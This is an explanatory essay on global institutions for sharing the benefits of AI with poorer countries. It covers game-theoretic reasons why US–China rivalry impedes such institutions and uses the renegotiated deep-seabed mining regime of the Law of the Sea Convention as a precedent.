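# Global institutions for sharing the benefits of AI, and why great-power rivalry makes them hard to build

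## What AI benefit sharing means and what a global body for it would do

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI, beyond what markets do on their own. This definition follows *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The main intended recipients are low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank classifies as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. The main prospective givers are the frontier AI states, the countries that host the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, chiefly the United States and China.

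Groups that otherwise agree on little support AI benefit sharing. A United Nations advisory body has called for it to support development. Trump administration officials have urged spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. The first principle in OpenAI's charter is "broadly distributed benefits."

Benefit sharing differs from ordinary trade because somebody acts to widen access. If a Kenyan firm buys a chatbot subscription at list price, that is trade. It becomes benefit sharing if a government or foundation pays part of the bill because the firm could not otherwise afford it. The distinction from foreign aid is less clear. A donor may well record a subsidised farming chatbot as aid, and Dennis and colleagues count larger aid budgets, financed by taxes on AI profits, among the ways to share. Benefit sharing is distinctive in that AI is either the thing provided or the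 source of the money. It also differs from safety regulation, which limits what people may do with AI, because it expands what they can do. Conditional access combines the two by offering benefits only to those who accept rules such as safety standards or inspection.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that "sharing" may be a polite word for dependency. Their objection matters for the design of a global body, because a country can receive a great deal and still have no say over what it receives.

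### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production: the inputs to AI, the finished systems, and the profits.

The inputs, or development resources, include compute (the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. The University of Cape Town (UCT) is setting up a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, for researchers from across Africa. UCT names Canada's International Development Research Centre among the funders, and Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* lists the cluster among British investments. Compute can also be shared remotely. According to van Rooyen (2026), in *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*, Finland has offered to help South African researchers use its Lumi supercomputer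 remotely. In either case, the chips are of little use without engineers, usable data and steady power. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026), in *Take the Train*, note that less than half of Africans have reliable grid electricity, and that under a quarter of the continent's higher-education students study scientific or technical subjects.

Access to systems means the use of a model that somebody else has built. It can come through an app, an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users need an internet connection, a device and a means of payment. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorised only about $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American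 AI technology. Access through apps and APIs also depends on the provider's continuing permission. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Once an open-weight model has been released, the developer cannot withdraw it, which protects the recipient but leaves the developer no way to stop misuse.

Financial proceeds are the profits and tax revenue that AI generates. The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Money is the most flexible benefit to share because recipients can spend it on whatever they need, such as clinics or chips. But the profits have to materialise, company law has to let directors give them away, and the payer has to keep its promise. Foreign aid gives reason to doubt that payers will do so.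 In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid.

### Why anyone would share, and why the reason matters

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for benefit sharing. The first is growth. AI could raise incomes and improve services in poorer countries, and sharing could soften the losses of workers there whose jobs AI automates. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A frontier AI state may share to win partners and markets, to draw other countries into common safety standards, or to make rivals less inclined to race.

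These motives can lead donors to spend the same money differently. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) compares two ways a donor could spend $1 million on computing for African start-ups. Credits with foreign cloud companies would give ten start-ups five hours a day on an Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020, for two years. GPUs installed in Africa and offered at a subsidised rate would serve 50% more start-ups, for twice as many hours a day, for five years or more. These are advocates' estimates, and Tsado founded a company that offers locally hosted GPU time. Tsado and Lee concede that the risks of local installation have so far deterred donors.

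A donor who cares only about growth would fund chips or cloud credits, whichever yields more useful computing per dollar. A donor who cares about self-determination would want Africans to own the chips even at a worse price, because local engineers would then learn to run a cluster and no foreign company could cut them off. A government with geopolitical aims would lean towards credits on its own companies' clouds, because the credits bring those companies customers and the government can withdraw the credits from a country that breaks export rules or sides with a rival. Tsado and Lee cite an American programme, the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, as an example of the credits approach.

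Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the geopolitical motive to prevail, and sharing to concentrate power further in the United States and China. They rely mostly on analogies with global health and outer space rather than the record of AI programmes. Still, a donor seeking to support recipients' self-determination and one pursuing geopolitical aims would disagree about whether the benefits should be revocable, and more money would not resolve that disagreement.

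### The size of the gap

The United States and China control far more compute than any other country. African developers and researchers who want to train models on data in their own languages have fewer than 1,000 GPUs to share across the whole continent, according to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026), a report on a speech by the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. This figure needs care because it appears in the reporter's words, not in a quotation from Gill, and the article cites no count behind it.

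The figure would be wrong as a total for all GPUs in Africa, since a single commercial site in Cape Town has more than 2,000, as Bannier (2026), *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, reports from a conference there. It is plausible as a count of GPUs open to researchers. Manouan and colleagues describe GPU systems in Tunisia, Morocco, South Africa, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire that together hold about 150 chips, many of them several generations old. This is not a full count, since they put the number of African supercomputers at up to 35. Research GPUs probably number in the hundreds and commercial ones in the thousands. Cassava Technologies, which owns the Cape Town site, hopes to deploy 40,000 GPUs across the continent by 2030. An executive of the group's data-centre business told the conference that even this would be relatively small beside major American installations.

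Few African developers can use much of the existing computing power. Tsado and Lee analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the continent's largest network of AI practitioners. Of these, 1% had GPUs on their own premises and another 4% could pay for cloud GPUs. The other 95% worked on ordinary laptops or on Google's free Colab service, which restricts use.

Cost relative to income explains a good part of this. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of annual GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. That must be a modest GPU, because Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000. Software was expensive too. When Dennis and colleagues checked in January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

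Many people could not use even a free model because they lack reliable internet access. About a third of the world's population lacked it, according to the same report. Around 90% of people in Europe and the Americas were online, compared with 37% in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2023. Within that region, one study found that 47% of city dwellers had access, compared with 12% of rural people.

### Whether markets will close it anyway

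A body set up to spread AI would waste its money if AI spreads by itself. Dennis and colleagues raise this objection to benefit sharing themselves, and the evidence they had by early 2025 makes it a serious one. Most people can benefit from a model without training one, and users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. API prices were falling fast, and the best open models came fairly close to the best closed ones.

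The report also estimated the remaining cost barrier. A month of moderate API use, with a million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a million received, cost about $18. That was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Newer models have since replaced that one, so these figures do not show what comparable use costs today. Lower token prices also may not reduce the bill for people who then use more tokens.

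In November 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member expert body, advised that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the panel's finding that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and curated local data. This supports the objection, but the panel added that results on any route depend on investment in data, skills and institutions, and that data, the layer with the most value for reuse, currently attracts the least investment. The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026) reports that the panel had warned in July that AI may worsen global inequality as adoption and investment grow unevenly.

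Renting compute can also be difficult for African developers. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026) describes a team that needed GPUs to train a model for African languages. With the big foreign cloud providers, the team faced queues of several weeks, prices in foreign currency and uncertainty about hosting the data outside Nigeria. Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) found that Google lists no African site for its own AI chips. Payment can be another obstacle. Manouan and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which only 4.2% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card, while cloud platforms barely support the mobile money that most customers there prefer.

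Yet commercial suppliers are emerging for African customers who can pay. The team in the AfricaNewsAnalysis story rented GPUs in Nigeria from Tsado's company for about 30% less than the alternatives it had considered. Cassava's sites also filled sooner than the group expected.

The objection therefore succeeds against a body that would mainly subsidise chatbots for people already online. It is much weaker for rural connections, public datasets and training, where few customers can pay and much of the gain goes to people other than the buyer. It does not apply to sharing financial proceeds, because cheap models spread the use of AI without redistributing the profits. Diffusion through open-weight models also lasts only as long as developers choose to release new ones, so a country that plans its schools or clinics around them has no guarantee of continued supply.

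### What a global body would do

A single donor can fund a computing cluster or a training course. The case for a global body is that it could handle tasks that donors do badly when they act separately. Chips, skills, data and electricity are useful mainly in combination, so someone has to bring them together. Donors may also hold back unless they can see others contributing. A common fund would spread the burden and, Dennis and colleagues suggest, might have more legitimacy than separate national schemes. States could also pool computing power, as European governments pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and grant time on it by agreed criteria. A body that shared powerful AI systems would have to check how recipients used them, since the same model may help both a hospital and a maker of biological weapons. Above all, the body would try to provide a credible commitment, a promise that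 others can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose by doing so.

Any such body has to answer six questions.

1. Who belongs? A universal body is open to all states and so has rivals inside it. A club keeps its benefits for chosen or aligned members, which makes agreement easier and leaves out many of the countries in need.
2. Who decides? Votes can go equally to every state, or by financial contribution, or partly to recipients. Frontier AI states are unlikely to hand valuable assets to a majority they cannot block, and recipients have little reason to trust a board that the givers control.
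3. Who pays? Governments, AI companies and philanthropists are all candidates. They may give voluntarily, or under an obligation fixed before anyone knows how large the profits will be.
4. Who receives? Equal shares per country favour small states, and shares per head favour India and China. The body could also put the least developed countries first. It must then choose between paying governments, which may divert the money, and paying individuals directly, which governments may resent as interference.
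5. On what conditions? Safety rules and inspection may reassure the givers. A requirement to use only the giver's cloud, or to build no competing model, would defeat the purpose for a country that wants technological independence.
6. What happens when a promise is broken? A recipient might pass chips to a third country, and the body could stop its supply. It is harder to say what the body could do to a frontier AI state that stops giving, although a recipient that had built its services around the gift might then be worse off than if it had never accepted.

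## Why rival powers hold back from sharing

The six questions above would be hard even for friendly governments. Rivals face further difficulties because each must also consider what a sharing arrangement would do for the other. Most of the theory on this concerns two states, one ahead of the other, which for AI usually means the United States and China rather than a donor and a poor country. A country such as Kenya is not racing either of them, but both care what it receives, because aid can bring influence and chips sent to one country can end up in another.

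### When the rival gains more

Realists, a school of international relations scholars, start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. In a passage that The Open University reproduces in its teaching material, the realist Kenneth Waltz wrote that even large gains for both sides will not produce cooperation while "each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this fear against theorists who argued that international institutions could help states work together. He wrote the value that a state places on a deal as

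U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them.

Suppose a joint computing fund would bring the United States gains worth 4, through new markets and common safety standards, and China gains worth 10. If k is 0.5, then U = 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, and the United States accepts. If k is 1, then U = 4 − 6 = −2, and it refuses, even though the fund would have left it better off. The United States refuses whenever k is above 2/3.

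If the two countries split the same 14 units equally, the gap would disappear and both would accept the deal at any value of k. Under Grieco's formula, rivals therefore reject lopsided agreements but can still accept balanced ones.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a harsher version of Grieco's formula to AI. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. When ψ is 1, an equal gain of 7 for each side is worth nothing to either, and when ψ is above 1, both would rather go without it. Grieco's formula ranks deals as this one does when ψ is k/(1 + k), which is always below 1, so equal gains always leave both sides better off. Whether an even split can satisfy the United States and China depends on which formula describes them better, and the 2026 paper assumes its coefficient instead of measuring it.

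A government's concern about relative gains, k, need not be fixed. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* explains this concern by states' circumstances, and criticises the habit of explaining it by different assumptions about what states want. On that view, k should vary with what is shared. It should be higher for advanced chips, which a rival's army can use, than for a chatbot that diagnoses cassava disease, which has little military use.

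Snidal (1991) made the best-known objection in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. He accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that the effect weakens when there are more competitors. The example above can illustrate why if we add a second rival that gains nothing from the fund and assume that the United States compares itself with the average of its two rivals. Their average gain is 5, so even at k = 1 the deal is worth 4 − (5 − 4) = 3 to the United States. A state that refuses such deals also risks others making them without it.

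This objection is weaker for AI than for most subjects. If the United States gave China's gain a weight of 80% and the third country's 20%, the weighted average would be 8 and the deal would be worth nothing to the United States. With any heavier weight on China, it would refuse again. A weight above 80% is easy to believe for frontier chips and models, where the two countries are far ahead of everyone else, but less plausible for crop data or teacher training. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central.

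In AI, rival powers would probably share within separate clubs of countries. Each power has reason to share with countries whose gains would not reach its rival, and to restrict exports whose benefits might, as the United States does with advanced chips. Each may even share more than it would without the rivalry, to win partners. Concern about relative gains therefore explains the lack of a common institution better than it would explain a lack of any sharing.

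### Whether the winner would keep its promise

A leader might offer a laggard part of the future gains from AI if the laggard stops racing. Let W now be the value of winning. If the laggard races, it has a probability p of winning and incurs a cost c, so it can expect pW − c. If it accepts the offer, it can expect qsW, where s is the promised share and q is the probability that the leader keeps its promise.

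If W = 100, p = 0.3, c = 5 and s = 0.4, racing is worth 30 − 5 = 25 to the laggard. The promised share is worth 40 if it arrives, so its expected value is 40q. The laggard accepts only if q is at least 25/40, or 0.625. A laggard that saw a 50% chance of the leader keeping its word would therefore race, even though the promised share would be worth much more than racing if it arrived.

If the leader offers a larger share, the laggard can accept with less confidence that the promise will be kept. An offer of half lowers the required probability to 0.5. A stronger laggard needs more confidence, because it has a better chance of winning the race. With p = 0.45, racing is worth 40, and the laggard would need to be certain that the leader would keep its promise. Close rivals therefore need the most trust in each other but are unlikely to have it.

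The leader shares to keep the laggard out of the race, so it has no reason to continue once the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models what happens when both sides foresee this. The leader makes regular payments while the laggard stays out, so the technological gap widens. As it widens, the laggard becomes less of a threat and the most that the leader would pay falls, in some cases to nothing. The laggard would do better to start racing just before the payments stop. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying sooner, and the laggard would then have to start racing sooner still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the two sides never make a deal. One large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

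Low- and middle-income countries are in a weaker position than the laggard in this example. Their chance of winning is close to zero, so they would gain by accepting almost any offer, but they also have no threat they could use to make the giver keep its promise.

Quick detection of cheating might raise q. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips with built-in means of checking compliance, assigns a value of 1 to continued cooperation and 0 to a catastrophe. The first state to cheat may have a chance of winning well above half if it can build a large lead before anyone notices, but rapid detection may bring that chance close to half.

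A power's chance of winning if it cheats can decide whether cheating is better than cooperating. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. A cheat with an 80% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28, which is better than cooperating. With a 50% chance, it can expect only 0.8, which is worse. But detection helps mainly against secret racing, since other powers would notice that a winner had stopped paying even without special chips.

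Stafford and Trager offer the best objection to doubts that rivals will keep their commitments. In their model, the leader can share technology instead of money. Each time it makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, and in return the laggard does no research. The gap stays constant, so the laggard could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue. Such deals can survive even when one side cannot observe whether the other is complying. For example, a laggard may have little to gain from secret research if the decisive breakthrough is probably far off, or if its experiments are likely to cause damaging accidents.

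The deal often works only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. In one numerical case, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind, but the laggard prefers to race when it is one behind, and the leader prefers to stop sharing when the gap is three or more. The deal also ends when the leader reaches "transformative AI", meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, and the leader keeps that last discovery to itself. The arrangement avoids the commitment problem by sharing discoveries before the breakthrough and promising nothing from it, so it would not help a country hoping for a share of the profits afterward.

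Another objection is that winning may be worth less than governments suppose. If racing carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that ruins the prize for everyone, the value of racing in the first example falls from 25 to 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19, and the laggard needs a q of only 0.475. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes this further, describing the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

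These arguments are about restraint, and they apply to sharing only if leaders believe in the danger. Even in a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to race is better off racing too. *The Manhattan Trap* also doubts that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

### Whether sharing technology starts a race

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may intensify competition and so make AI development less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the clearest account of how this could happen. It examines when a state would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe.

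In the model, two states compete to be the first to put a powerful technology to successful use. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the second level can reduce the risk by using a less capable version that it understands better. A state at the first level has no such option, and the risk disappears only at the third level. A disaster gives both states −1; otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing to this particular rival.

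When enmity is moderate, a laggard at the first level waits, because deploying its crude version would risk a disaster to avoid a defeat it could live with. If it catches up to the second level, it can deploy the cautious version, and the gamble becomes worth taking. The overall risk of disaster then rises. The same happens when the laggard's crude version has little chance of working, even if enmity is high. A transfer of technology could therefore draw a state into a race it would otherwise have skipped.

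When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up lowers the shared risk instead of raising it. Such a laggard is already desperate enough to deploy its basic version, and catching up lets it pursue the same goal more safely. The main proof uses the product of enmity and the probability that a basic version takes effect, for good or ill. If this product is no more than twice the disaster risk of the cautious version, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology. Catching up increases the danger when the product is between that level and a second, higher threshold, and reduces the danger above the second threshold.

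Even safety advice can backfire in this model. In one calculation with fairly low enmity, the laggard stays out as long as deploying its most capable version carries a disaster risk above about 17%. Advice that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would lead both states to deploy their most capable versions, increasing the overall danger. A much larger improvement would still make everyone safer. A global body would have to take this into account if it regarded safety know-how as the one thing it could share without controversy.

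How far this argument applies to benefit sharing depends on the recipient. A few hundred research GPUs will not make any African country a contender. The argument does apply to transfers between the United States and China inside a universal body, to technology that leaks to one of them through a third country, and to recipients already fairly close to the frontier. Dennis and colleagues mention France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities in early 2025.

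The kind of help matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower six months behind the leader. It distinguishes this lag from the "catch-up time", which is how many months the leader could halt and still remain ahead. A gift of compute would leave today's lag unchanged but shorten the catch-up time, because the follower would advance faster.

A recent model of competition between AI companies suggests that sharing could instead weaken the incentive to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that three racing labs would get through a rapid AI takeoff in 18 months, but that a common rule on research would extend this to 69 months. In the model, the labs would slow to the same coordinated pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But this requires every lab to publish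 everything without delay, and the model covers labs rather than states. If an international body distributed only selected technology, some months late, the leader would still have much to gain from being ahead.

Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to decide which great power to help. They suggest that reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may be more effective. In their model, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, whatever the gap between the states. A sharing body could therefore do some good by making rivals less hostile, even if the technology it transferred did some harm.

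Sharing money may have a different effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does not model payments, but in its framework a payment would leave the recipient's knowledge unchanged. The recipient could still spend the money on engineers and chips, and a payment for hospitals might free other funds for AI development. But this spending takes time to produce results, and export controls can limit what the recipient can buy. A cash transfer to a poor country with no frontier developers is very unlikely to start a race.

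Payments bring back the commitment problem. If the leader pays the laggard but keeps its technology, its lead grows and its reason to pay shrinks. Stafford and Trager found cases in which only payments could sustain a deal and others in which only technology could. Only technology worked when ordinary discoveries came quickly but the decisive breakthrough was probably a long way off, because the laggard could then predict fairly well when payments would stop.

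Sharing technology prevents a race in one of these models and can provoke one in the other. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard receives older discoveries on condition that it does no research of its own, and it never closes the gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard can catch up without promising anything in return. Sharing between rivals looks much safer with conditions than without them, provided that the giver can enforce them.

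### Why a lasting deal takes longer to agree

Even if the United States and China both wanted a common body and trusted each other to respect its rules, they would still have to agree on those rules. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost all international cooperation involves two problems in sequence. States first bargain over which of several acceptable agreements to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they chose.

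Earlier theorists had concentrated on enforcement. They found that states cooperate more easily under a long "shadow of the future", when they care about later payoffs and expect to keep dealing with each other, because a state that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agreed, but pointed out that a long future also makes the terms of an agreement matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

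His model has two possible deals. State 1 receives x under the first and a smaller amount, y, under the second, and State 2 receives the remainder of 1. Until one side gives in, the two bear costs of c₁ and c₂ per year. Neither knows when the other will yield. If they do not settle immediately, the expected wait in years is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where r is the annual rate at which states discount the future. A low r means a long shadow.

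Suppose one deal splits the gains 70 to 30 and the other 30 to 70, and each side loses 0.2 for each year without a deal. The difference between the deals is 0.4 and the square bracket equals 1, so the expected wait is 0.4/r. That is four years at a discount rate of 10% and eight years at 5%.

A lower discount rate prolongs haggling but makes an agreement easier to enforce. Suppose a cheat gains 1.5 a year until the other side can respond, after which cooperation ends for good. At a discount rate of 10%, both deals meet Fearon's condition for a stable agreement if the response comes within about three and a half years. At 5%, the response can take about seven years. Halving the rate doubles both the delay in detection that an agreement can survive and the expected haggling.

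A global AI body would probably try to set votes and shares for decades, which gives rival powers a reason to bargain for a long time over its founding terms. They would settle sooner if delay hurt them more. If each power lost 0.7 a year from delay instead of 0.2, the expected wait at 5% would fall from eight years to four. But the people who lose most from delay live in countries without chips or reliable internet, and their losses affect the bargaining only as far as Washington and Beijing care about them.

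Governments that expect AI to transform their relationship within a few years might discount the future far more heavily. At a discount rate of 50%, the expected wait in this example would be under ten months, but the agreement would last only if each side could respond to cheating within about eight months.

Fearon also noted that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they do not expect anyone to enforce. They can hold out forever or accept terms they do not intend to keep. A declaration on sharing AI that every government signs within weeks may therefore be a sign that none of them expects to give up much.

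The model's obvious weakness is that real negotiators have more than two deals to choose from. They can trade money against votes, or split the difference. Fearon conceded this, but observed that negotiators on arms control and trade often appear to wait for the other side to move, perhaps because a government needs its own ministries and interest groups to agree before it can make a new offer. States can also lower the stakes by signing for a few years or scheduling a renegotiation, although a shorter agreement gives them less to lose by cheating. The argument also predicts delay more than failure, and the United States and the Soviet Union did build a nuclear agency together during the Cold War.

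### Free-riding among donors

Donors that wish each other well may still underfund a common body. Suppose ten friendly governments each decide whether to pay 1 into a fund. Each contribution gives every government a benefit of 0.3, through larger export markets or better control of disease, for a total of 3. If all ten pay, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. A government that keeps its money while the other nine pay gains 2.7. Every government therefore has an incentive not to pay, and if all of them act on it, the fund receives nothing.

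No government in this example minds the others' gains, so k is zero, and none has broken a promise or entered a race. As an example of a problem structured this way, Fearon cites a 1966 study by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser of arms spending within alliances, whose members are on the same side. Rich countries' poor record on the UN aid target probably has more to do with free-riding and domestic politics than with rivalry, since many of those countries are allies too.

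Free-riding and worry about relative gains are easy to confuse because both leave a fund short of money, but they lead a country to react differently when another country offers to pay. If China offered to fund an entire African computing network, a United States that only wanted to free-ride would welcome the savings. A United States worried about relative gains would make a competing offer or discourage African governments from accepting.

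These problems also have different remedies. In the ten-donor example, each government could pledge to pay only if all the others did. A government that held back would then get nothing instead of 2.7, so all ten would do better to pay. But that pledge would not make the United States less concerned about Chinese gains, or give a country behind in an AI race more reason to believe that the winner would share the proceeds.

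## Deep seabed mining and the treaty the United States never ratified

Governments once tried to answer most of the six questions about a sharing body in a binding treaty, long before there were any profits to divide. The profits were to come from polymetallic nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares it and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind".

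The phrase has legal consequences. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate it. Rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and a new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, acts on mankind's behalf. A company can own the nodules it lifts only if it follows the Authority's rules. The Authority must share the financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing states and to peoples who have not yet gained independence.

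### The bargain of 1982

Every state that joins the Convention becomes a member of the Authority, which is based in Jamaica. Each member has one vote in an Assembly, and a 36-member Council makes executive decisions. The 1982 design also gave the Authority a mining arm, the Enterprise, which would extract, process and sell minerals itself, and required member governments to fund its first mine site.

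The Enterprise would get its sites through the reserved-area rule. A company applying for a contract had to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its data on both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose one part, which it kept for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If a company split a $10 billion area into parts worth $6 billion and $4 billion, the Authority could take the $6 billion part, so the company did best by dividing the area evenly. The Authority also got a surveyed site without paying for the survey. The rule works only if the Authority knows as much about the two parts as the company does, which is why the data had to include the abundance of nodules and their metal content.

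Because a site is of little use without the equipment to mine it, each contract required the company to license its mining technology to the Enterprise on request. The Enterprise had to pay for the license on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms, and could request one only if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. The company also could not use a supplier's proprietary equipment unless the supplier promised to license it too. Developing countries that mined the reserved half of a site could claim licenses on the same terms.

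Limits on production protected developing countries that mined the same metals on land and would lose income if prices fell. For up to 25 years, the Authority would cap total seabed production of nickel at

ceiling = G₁ + 0.6 × G₂

where G₁ is the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before seabed mining began, and G₂ is the growth since then, both measured on a trend line. Suppose consumption started at 1 million tonnes and grew by 3% a year. G₁ would be about 159,000 tonnes. By the fifth year of mining G₂ would be about 185,000, and the ceiling would be about 270,000 tonnes, or a fifth of world consumption. The treaty set aside 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and allowed no mine more than 46,500, which left room for about five full-sized private mines.

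Negotiators wrote the payment rates into the treaty. A company would pay $1 million a year from the start of its contract. Once it was mining, it could choose to pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. A mine producing $500 million of metal a year would have paid $25 million a year at first and $60 million from the eleventh year. Or the company could pay 2% of the metals' value, later 4%, plus 35% to 70% of its net proceeds from mining, depending on its rate of return.

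### Why the Reagan administration refused

The negotiating conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Ronald Reagan (1982) announced that it would not sign. He noted that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's gross national product. He approved of most of the treaty, including its navigation rules, but listed five problems with the seabed part. He said it would deter mining, give the United States too small a role in decisions, and let amendments bind the country without its approval. He also objected that it forced companies to transfer technology and might let national liberation movements share the benefits, and that it did not assure future miners of access.

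Other industrial countries shared some of these objections. In December 1982 Lord Belstead, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the seabed mining terms, including technology transfer, were "not acceptable" (Hansard, 1982).

The treaty's text supports several of Reagan's complaints. A company with an approved site still needed a separate authorisation to produce, and if applications exceeded the nickel ceiling, the Authority would choose among them. On the Council, the socialist states of Eastern Europe were guaranteed at least three seats, while the United States was guaranteed one only while it was the largest consumer of the minerals. The complaint about decisions was weaker for benefit sharing, because the Council had to adopt those rules by consensus, so any member could block them.

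But that veto might not have lasted. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If it could not agree within five years, three-quarters of member states could adopt amendments, which would bind everyone once three-quarters had ratified them. The richest country therefore had reason to doubt that the limits on its own obligations would last, although poor countries usually have the most reason to doubt that a sharing promise will last.

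Reagan also conceded that markets did not yet justify mining the deep seabed and that nobody knew when they would, so his government was refusing terms for an industry that did not exist. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last.

### What governments gave up in 1994

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) records that 61 states had ratified the Convention by July 1994, nearly all of them developing countries. With only those members, the Authority would have had few of the companies able to mine the seabed and few of the governments able to fund its work. After four years of consultations, states adopted the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

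The Agreement cancelled the duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. The Enterprise must do its first mining through joint ventures. Until it operates independently, the Authority's secretariat carries out its functions, which are mostly studies. The Agreement also ended compulsory technology transfer. The Enterprise and developing countries must now look for technology on the open market, and if they can't get it there, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to help. Finally, the Agreement removed the nickel ceiling, the fixed payment rates and the power to impose amendments through the review conference.

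Reserved areas survived in a weaker form. The company that surveyed a reserved site has the first right to join the Enterprise in mining it. If the Enterprise does not apply for the site within 15 years, the company may do so, provided it offers to make the Enterprise a partner.

The new voting rules gave the main economic interests a veto. Three chambers have four Council members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters of the same minerals from land. Developing countries elected to the other seats form a fourth chamber. If the Council can't reach consensus, most decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block them. Three large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

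The Agreement also offers a seat among the consumers to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in November 1994, which was the United States. Because the date is fixed, China could not claim the seat by overtaking the American economy.

UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* argues that these changes met all of Reagan's objections and would let the United States block most of the Authority's substantive decisions. The United States could block mining regulations, which the Council adopts by consensus, and financial decisions, which the Council takes on the recommendation of a Finance Committee that also works by consensus. The five largest contributors to the budget have seats on that committee until the Authority can fund itself. To block other decisions, the United States would need two allies in its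 chamber. The Agreement did not quite meet every objection, because the treaty still contains the words about peoples without full independence, although the United States could veto any rule that paid them.

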